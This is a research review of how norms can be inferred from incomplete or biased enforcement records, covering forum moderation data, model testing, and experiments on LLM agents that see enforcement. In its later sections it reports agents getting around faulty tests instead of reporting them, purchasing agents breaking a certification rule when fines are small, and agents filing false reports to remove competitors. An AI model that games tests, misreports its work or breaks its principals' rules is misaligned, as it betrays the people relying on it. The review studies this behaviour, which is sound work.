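It makes sense to ask moderators about their decisions, because they know things about them that no outsider can work out. A stated reason can show which rule a removal was meant to enforce, or that the removal had nothing to do with the text. But the stated reason isn't always what caused the decision. Balagopalan and colleagues note that US Supreme Court justices vote on a case before one of them writes the reasons, and that many government agencies explain a decision only if someone challenges it. They also cite research in which people's views of the facts shifted to support the verdict they were leaning towards. A moderator who removes an irritating comment and then looks for a rule to cite may sincerely believe that the rule was the reason.

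An analyst can check a stated reason by applying it to other cases. If moderators say they removed a comment for being off-topic, the analyst can show them ten equally off-topic comments by other users. If they would leave most of those up, the stated reason is at best incomplete.

It also helps to ask moderators whether they would have removed random comments that are still online, had they seen them. A yes suggests that they missed the comment and a no suggests that they permit it, which addresses the main ambiguity of an unpunished act. Their answers may be stricter than their real behaviour, since endorsing a rule is easier than dealing with an angry user. Including comments that they reviewed and approved a few months ago gives some idea of how much stricter the answers are.

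Appeals provide evidence about false sanctions, as do moderators' reversals in Reddit's logs. It is hard to estimate an error rate from them because people choose whether to appeal. Suppose moderators remove 1,000 comments, 100 of them wrongly. Of the users whose comments were wrongly removed, 30% appeal, compared with 5% of the others. That makes 30 justified appeals and 45 unjustified ones. If the moderators decide every appeal correctly, they will reverse 40% of the appealed removals but only 3% of all removals. The true error rate, 10%, is between these two figures, as it always will be if appeals are decided correctly and wrongly sanctioned people are at least as likely to appeal as everyone else.

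The second condition can fail. In a tax audit conducted by mail, the IRS generally disallows the disputed item if the taxpayer doesn't reply in time. Elzayn and colleagues note that poorer households can have particular trouble understanding the letter, finding the documents or getting expert help. Taxpayers can appeal to an IRS office or a federal court, but someone who couldn't answer the first letter seems unlikely to do either. The data will then show an uncontested violation by someone who may have followed the rules.

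Appeals also come almost entirely from people who received a sanction, so they reveal little about violations that enforcers missed. A second moderator can avoid both problems by reviewing a random sample of removed and surviving comments without seeing the first decision. This review still can't reveal a habit that all the moderators share, such as removing criticism of themselves.

### Testing the finished model

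The main test set for a model should be a random sample of all acts, with judgments of whether each one breaks the intended norm. Testing only on sanctions held out from training is not enough, because if moderators missed 90% of insults in both the training and test data, a model that ignores most insults will still score well. Before seeing any results, the developers should decide who will judge the sample and what counts as a pass. They should also keep the sample out of training, including later retraining.

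Evaluators should then score the model on both the random sample and the held-back sanctions. If one version agrees with the moderators more often than another but with the judges less often, it has probably become better at imitating the moderators' habits, and someone who wants the intended norm should choose the other version.

A second test uses matched pairs, which are identical except for who acted. The tester shows the model 500 comments twice each, attributed once to an established user and once to a newcomer. Suppose the verdict changes for 40 comments, and in 30 of those the model is stricter with the newcomer. If the model were equally likely to favour either side, a split this uneven would happen only about 0.2% of the time. Before testing, someone has to decide which differences between people should matter. For example, a forum may let only moderators post announcements, and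 a joke about a group can mean something different when a member of the group tells it.

A model can pass this test and still treat groups unequally. The IRS's automated selection would probably pass, because it doesn't use race and so would treat identical returns from a Black taxpayer and a white taxpayer the same way. But it still contributes to a large racial disparity through the kinds of error it targets. The tester should therefore also use the random sample to compare how often the model flags each group's permitted acts and how often it misses each group's violations.

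Rarely enforced rules need separate scores, because an average can hide a model's poor performance on them. If one comment in 100 breaks a rule, a model that never detects a violation is still right 99% of the time. The share of violations that the model detects is a more useful measure. If a model detects 40 of 50 known violations, it scores 80%, and its true detection rate is probably between 66% and 90%. If it scored 80% on only ten violations, the range would be about 44% to 97%.

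Finding 50 violations at random would take about 5,000 checks for a rule that one comment in 100 breaks, and 50,000 for a rule that one in 1,000 breaks. For the rules that are broken least often, testers can search for likely violations, ask members for examples or write their own. They should report these results separately, since violations that people can easily find or imagine may also be easier for a model to detect. Testers can then compare the model's score for each rule with the moderators' estimated catch rate. If the model does badly on exactly the rules that moderators rarely enforce, even though people find those violations easy to recognise, it has probably learned the enforced norm.

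The results will go out of date once moderators start using the model to decide what to read. A forum can guard against this by having moderators read some comments chosen at random without the model, perhaps one in every 20 they read. These comments provide a fresh test set and are also the safest data for training the next version.

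## How AI agents react to enforcement they can see

A language model can also see enforcement while it is working, for example in a message about a colleague's fine or a log of accepted and rejected work. Its reaction then depends on what it infers from that text. Suppose an AI purchasing agent reads that another office paid a fine for using an uncertified supplier. It might conclude that the company takes the certification rule seriously, which is a belief about the norm. It might also conclude that audits are more common than it had thought, which is a belief about the catch rate. If the message includes the supplier's name and the amount saved, the agent also learns a cheaper way to do the job.

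An agent that has learned the norm is likely to follow it even where nobody checks, while one that has learned only how often violations are caught is likely to comply mainly where audits are likely. Most experiments record only whether the agent broke a rule, so working out which of the two it learned takes some care. The agents' instructions also usually state the rule, so the agents just have to decide how much it matters, which is easier than inferring the rule from sanctions.

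### A small fine and a large drop in compliance

In the purchasing experiments by Okamoto and colleagues, an employee asks an office chatbot which of five printer toner suppliers to use. The cheapest charges $2,800. The cheapest with the environmental certificate charges $5,200, delivers more slowly and has worse reviews. The researchers varied the wording of the rule, the size of the fine and the chance of an audit, and ran each combination about 25 times on each of twelve models.

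The study tested three accounts of why people obey rules. In deterrence theory, people comply when the expected penalty is greater than what they would gain by breaking the rule. In legitimacy theory, they comply because they accept the authority behind the rule. In expressive theories, a law changes behaviour by signalling what other people consider acceptable.

Deterrence makes the most precise predictions. Complying costs $2,400 more than breaking the rule. With the smallest fine, also $2,400, the chatbot learned that an audit was "unlikely but possible", which the researchers count as a 20% chance. The expected fine is $480, so breaking the rule is cheaper. A $4,800 fine with a 50% chance of an audit makes the two options cost the same, and a $7,200 fine with an 80% chance makes compliance cheaper.

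Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100% to 34% when the prompt presented certification as a requirement and added the small fine. Compliance rose to 86% with the medium fine and 100% with the large one. That rise fits deterrence, but the fall doesn't seem to. Okamoto and colleagues compare the fall to Gneezy and Rustichini's (2000) study of daycare centres, in which parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine. The parents seemed to treat the fine as a price for being late.

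Deterrence could be a simpler explanation for all four figures, because the prompt without a fine didn't rule out a penalty. A buyer who knows only that state law requires certified suppliers might expect something much worse than a $2,400 fine, such as a lawsuit. Learning the actual amount would then lower the expected penalty. A prompt stating that violations carried no penalty would help settle this. If a fine turns a prohibition into a price, compliance should be higher with no penalty than with a small one.

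The researchers also tried other words for the fine, using a vaguer version of the rule. At the medium level, Gemini complied 64% of the time when the prompt used the word "fine" and 28% when it used "charge", which fits the idea that the model treats the penalty as a price. But it complied 60% of the time with "surcharge", which doesn't fit that idea. With so few trials, some of these differences could be due to chance.

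Most models reacted less than Gemini when the rule was a clear requirement. Five complied every time, whatever the fine, and adding the small fine cut compliance by more than half only in Gemini and Gemma 4 31B. The models were much more sensitive to the fine under a vaguer wording, in which the chatbot was told that the state had enacted a regulation "covering purchases over $1k", but not that it had to use a certified supplier. Adding the small fine to this version lowered compliance in nine of the twelve models, and by more than 50 percentage points in three. Some of the models' choices under this wording may reflect doubt about what the norm was.

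Okamoto and colleagues think legitimacy best describes the models that complied regardless of the wording or the fine. We would also expect this steadiness from models trained to follow instructions, whoever wrote them. In a further test, they added a note in which the procurement director authorised the chatbot to use any supplier and promised to deal with questions about compliance. Compliance fell to zero in 15 of the 48 combinations of model and fine. The models may have accepted the director's authority or inferred that the director would prevent any penalty.

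The agents had seldom overlooked the rule when they broke it. In 96% of 6,743 violations across the experiments, the response mentioned the rule or its enforcement but still recommended an uncertified supplier.

### News that someone else was caught

Okamoto and colleagues found that with the vague rule and the small fine, Grok 4.1 Fast complied 8% of the time. When the employee added that another office, in Austin, had just paid a fine for using an uncertified supplier, the model complied 92% of the time.

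The message changed several things at once by showing that audits happen, giving the fine as $4,800 instead of $2,400, and adding that the legal department wanted people to keep the case in mind. At $4,800, compliance saves money only if the chance of a fine is above 50%, and one fine in another office is weak evidence that it is that high. Grok may have overreacted to a single case, or it may have concluded that the company cared about the rule.

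Another result suggests that beliefs about the norm also affected compliance. Grok's compliance rose from 8% to 68% when the prompt mentioned that local community groups were criticising companies without certified suppliers, even though the official fine stayed the same. This supports the expressive account, although a company might also comply to avoid bad publicity.

News that the Austin office had broken the rule and escaped an audit had a smaller effect. It significantly reduced compliance in only two models, Nemotron 3 Super (by 41 points) and Grok (by 28). Some models had little room to fall. Grok's compliance, for example, was already at 8% with the small fine. When the prompt mentioned no fine, the same news reduced Grok's compliance from 60% to 8%.

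A careful reasoner should also learn less from an escape than from a fine when audits are rare. Suppose an agent thinks audits catch either 10% or 50% of violations. One fine multiplies the odds of the 50% rate by 5, while one escape multiplies them by 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, because most violators escape if the catch rate is low. So the models' uneven reactions may not be a mistake.

### Permission or a working method?

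The coding agents in Vaid's experiments also knew the rule. Each received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions prohibited getting around the tests and asked agents to report any task they couldn't complete. But an automatic check labeled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and labeled everything else "rejected". The check therefore enforced the reverse of the written rule, accepting successful cheats and rejecting correct work.

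Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. About 16,000 of them used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated 7% of the time when working alone. Seeing that a teammate's cheat had been accepted raised this to 94%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

To find out how much of this was permission and how much was a working method, Vaid showed agents the same cheat with different labels, and tested what happened when they saw no cheat at all. These results are all for GPT-5.6 Luna:

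| What the agent saw | Agents who cheated |
|---|---|
| The task alone | 7% |
| A sentence explaining that code which passes the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| A teammate's cheat, which an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the teammate | 68% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 96% |

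Only the last two rows come from the same experiment, so the other comparisons are rough. The cheating method was the same in those two rows, so the increase in cheating came from the sentence labeling the cheat as accepted. An honest teammate's warning also worked much better when the cheat had no label. After the warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat and 82% copied one labeled as accepted.

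Seeing an example of the cheat also influenced the agents. A third cheated after a reviewer had rejected the cheat, and two thirds cheated after reading that a teammate had been penalized for it. In networks of 256 agents where no work carried a label, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Among agents working alone, 12 of 60 cheated after seeing a working example with no author or label, compared with 4 of 60 without the example. Attributing the example to a teammate whose work had passed made no further difference in that experiment.

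Agents could also learn from honest failures. When the record showed six teammates whose correct code had failed the faulty test, 14% of agents cheated, compared with none when the record was empty. The agents that cheated had seen no cheating and no permission to cheat. They may have concluded that the test would reject honest work, meaning that its false sanction rate was high.

For this model, the label and the example both contributed. "Permission" is also ambiguous, since an agent may believe that the norm allows an act or only that nobody will punish it. The note about the audit should have weakened both beliefs, so the drop from 96% to 68% doesn't show which mattered.

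Vaid looked for more direct evidence inside a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, by measuring how closely its internal activity resembled its activity after being told that cheating was allowed. On a scale where working alone scored 0 and explicit permission scored 1, a teammate's cheat scored 0.49 when labeled as accepted (95% interval 0.36 to 0.61) and 0.35 when unlabeled (0.22 to 0.47). The scores are consistent with the model registering a teammate's cheat partly as permission, but because the intervals overlap considerably, the scores give little information about how much the label adds.

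The effect could carry over to a new problem. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation even though its record was empty, compared with 32% of agents that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes, the gap shrank to 39% versus 32%, so the earlier agents had mostly not passed on a lasting belief about the norm.

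A correct decision can also set a misleading example. In *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026), an agent guards a queue and decides which items to release. After correctly releasing a permitted item, it was more likely to release a similar-looking restricted one. In most of the affected models, changing the earlier action in the agent's history changed the later one, and stating whether each item was restricted removed the effect. These agents overgeneralised from an accurate record of what was allowed. A record of accepted work could cause the same error if it leaves out the detail that made the work acceptable.

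### What one teammate can change

Vaid's agents saw a teammate's code, which gave them both an example and a method. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) varied only what a teammate said. They wanted to test differential association, a theory from criminology that people learn both rule-breaking and the justifications for it from others. The theory is hard to test on people because rule-breakers may choose friends who also break rules, whereas AI agents don't choose their teammates.

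The experiment had 420 teams of three agents, each team using one of seven models. Every agent had a coding task with a faulty test. To add pressure, the researchers mentioned three failed attempts in the instructions. They also controlled a fourth team member, which either wrote in the team chat that it had cheated and that everyone did, wrote that it had left the test failing and explained why, or posted nothing.

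Overall, 62.9% of agents cheated when this teammate was silent, 66.2% when it admitted cheating and 55.7% when it described the honest solution. Both differences from silence were statistically significant after the researchers accounted for the model and the task. But the averages hide how much the models differed:

| Model | Honest teammate | Silent teammate | Cheating teammate |
|---|---|---|---|
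| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 45% | 78% | 98% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 73% | 78% | 90% |
| Kimi K3 | 73% | 83% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Without DeepSeek, the average would be 60.3% with a silent teammate and 60.8% with a cheating one. The experiment provides good evidence that a single message can sway some models, but not that it sways most of them. Timing may explain part of the difference between models. By their first test run, 86% of the GPT-5.6 Sol agents had cheated, before the teammate posted anything, and none of them read the message. DeepSeek and Qwen agents had usually tried an honest solution first.

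The honest teammate's effect helps separate the influence of norms from that of methods. The teammate's message contained no way to cheat, yet it reduced DeepSeek's cheating by 33 points. The agents may have learned that the team accepted honest failure, but the message also showed them what to do instead of cheating.

Agents' explanations are further evidence that they were learning about a norm. Among agents that cheated, 13.7% of those that had heard from the cheating teammate described cheating as normal, compared with 3.4% of those that had heard nothing. Some called it "the team norm" after hearing from only one agent, even though their instructions came from someone else. However, they could have been borrowing an excuse for something they would have done anyway. Such claims were also rare and hard to classify, and agreement between the two AI judges that looked for them was only moderate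 after correction for chance.

Half of the teams also learned that a human auditor would review the chat. The share of agents that discussed their tasks, which the instructions prohibited, rose from 3.2% to 6.3%, although the researchers had expected it to fall. Most of the posts pointed out the faulty test, and some addressed the team lead, so agents may have seen the auditor as someone who could help. Cheating was slightly less common in the monitored teams, but the researchers had not planned that comparison. Monitoring can have a worse side effect in training, where penalizing only detected misconduct can teach a model to conceal it.

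### When agents report each other

*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) studies enforcement by the agents themselves rather than by people or automatic checks. Agents could report one another in three simulations: marketing products on social media, running competing chatbot services and fishing from a shared lake. Every agent knew the norms, such as a ban on deceptive advertising. In the simplest system, a single report removed an agent from the simulation, and it earned nothing afterwards.

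The researchers designed half of the agents to misbehave, either by instructing them to win at all costs or by training them on unrelated bad material, such as harmful medical advice. The agents trained in this way broke more norms, and in the marketing and chatbot simulations they also filed many false reports against competitors. As a result, the system removed compliant agents almost as fast as violators.

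An observer can learn almost nothing about the norm from removals in that situation, because violations and permitted acts lead to sanctions at about the same rate. The record could even be misleading. When the researchers explicitly told the misbehaving agents to use reports as a weapon, the simplest system did slightly worse than chance at removing violators rather than compliant agents.

Agents trained on bad material made false reports much less often in the fishing simulation than in another setting. Overfishing leaves less for everyone, so even a selfish competitor has a reason to report real violators. The record these agents produced was therefore fairly informative in the fishing simulation but poor in the other setting. Knowing what a reporter stands to gain helps in judging how far to trust a report.

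Ye and Steinhardt then tested ways to make reporting more reliable. Having a small language model check every report helped in all 12 combinations of simulation and misbehaving agent, but false reporters faced no penalty and could try again. Removing agents after one rejected report deterred abuse but also removed honest agents that had made a mistake.

Their most consistent system gives each reporter a reputation. An agent with V valid and F false reports has a reputation of

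(2 + V) / (3 + V + k × F(F + 1)/2)

Each false report carries a larger penalty than the one before, and k sets how severe the penalties are. A new agent starts with a reputation of 2/3. With k = 3, an agent with five valid and five false reports falls to 7/53, or about 0.13. When agents report a target, the system adds up their reputations and checks the target only once the total reaches 2/3. One report from a new agent is enough, but six are needed from agents with a reputation of 0.13. The system ranked first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations.

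Someone learning a norm from peer reports could use the same information to give less weight to sanctions from unreliable reporters and to treat rejected reports as evidence that the reported act was permitted. The experiments didn't test this because the agents already knew the norms. The results also depend on a language model's judgment of which acts were violations. This model agreed with a more expensive model about 81% to 89% of the time and tended to miss violations, so some reports counted as false may have been accurate.

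### Expecting too much punishment

An agent's expectations about punishment affect what it can learn from seeing no punishment. To find out what models expect, Rai, Kuang and colleagues built the NormReact data set from 450 everyday norm violations (*Beyond Right and Wrong*, 2026). They asked 871 people in the United States what observers would and should do, with options including confronting the person, gossiping, informing an authority and doing nothing. They then put the same questions to six language models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus.

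People's answers depended heavily on how well the observer knew the violator. "Do nothing" accounted for 22% of responses for family and close friends, 38% for acquaintances and 60% for strangers. Physical or verbal confrontation fell from 35% for family and close friends to 8% for strangers. The models predicted too many sanctions, and their predictions matched people's answers least well for strangers. Some open models overestimated gossip among acquaintances by as much as 66 percentage points. When asked what observers *should* do, models tended to switch from gossip to confrontation, while people still preferred restraint.

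This bias could make a model too quick to treat an unpunished act as permitted. Suppose the model starts with even odds that a norm exists, then sees someone do the act in front of a stranger, who says nothing. If strangers object to 40% of violations and 1% of permitted acts, the probability that the norm exists should fall to about 38%. A model that expected strangers to object to 90% of violations would lower it to about 9%. The forum newcomer made the same mistake when it assumed too high a catch rate.

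Rai and colleagues measured expectations, not actual reactions. They point out that people may also overestimate how often others enforce norms, which would put the models even further from reality. The raters disagreed about some of the acts and considered only 78% of the situations socially inappropriate.

One possible cause of the bias is that the models' training text contains too much outrage and too little everyday restraint. If so, the text, like an enforcement record, underreports the violations people let pass. People write about confronting a rude passenger but seldom about ignoring one. Rai and colleagues also suggest that later training may reward decisive moral judgments, but they didn't test either explanation.

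### Learning from a long and biased record

No experiment described here tests whether an agent can infer the intended norm from a long record that omits most violations, includes some false sanctions and treats groups unequally. Vaid's record is misleading, but the agents already know the rule, and the experiment tests whether they obey it. Okamoto and colleagues mention one or two cases of enforcement at a time. The closest experiments on inference use sanctions much more reliable than real ones.

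In Wynn and colleagues' discussion groups, as in the NormGym benchmark, every violation of the hidden norm drew a sanction. Yet a newcomer that could look back over its last ten discussions learned hardly any norms, even when it ran on Claude Sonnet. Adding a separate component for inferring norms helped considerably, though unevenly. Newcomers with components designed to focus on sanctions copied fewer of the group's unenforced habits, but still copied many.

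Other research uses single cases. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) gives five models stories in which someone follows or breaks a norm. A violator may get no reaction, gentle advice or a scolding, and in one version a bystander also scolds others for staying silent. These stories can show whether a model understands what a sanction means, but not whether it can tell a rare sanction from a mistake. People do adjust their beliefs within a single story, as participants in Tan and Ong's study did when they saw someone litter and thought a norm against littering was less likely to exist, before any bystander reacted.

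A direct test would be fairly easy to build. Researchers could invent a forum with arbitrary norms, so that the agent couldn't rely on knowing that most forums prohibit insults. They could generate 1,000 comments, remove violations at rates that differ by topic and author, and add some mistaken removals. The agent would read the log and answer two questions about each new comment: whether moderators would remove it, and whether the forum's norms prohibit it. Because the agent would be judging comments rather than completing a task, it would have no method to copy.

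An agent would be treating the enforced norm as the intended one if it always gave the same answer when asked whether a comment was permitted and whether moderators would leave it up. The researchers could then tell the agent that no moderator had been online at night. If it had counted night-time comments staying up as evidence that they were permitted, it should now disregard that evidence. It should still be at least as confident as before that moderators would leave similar comments up at night.
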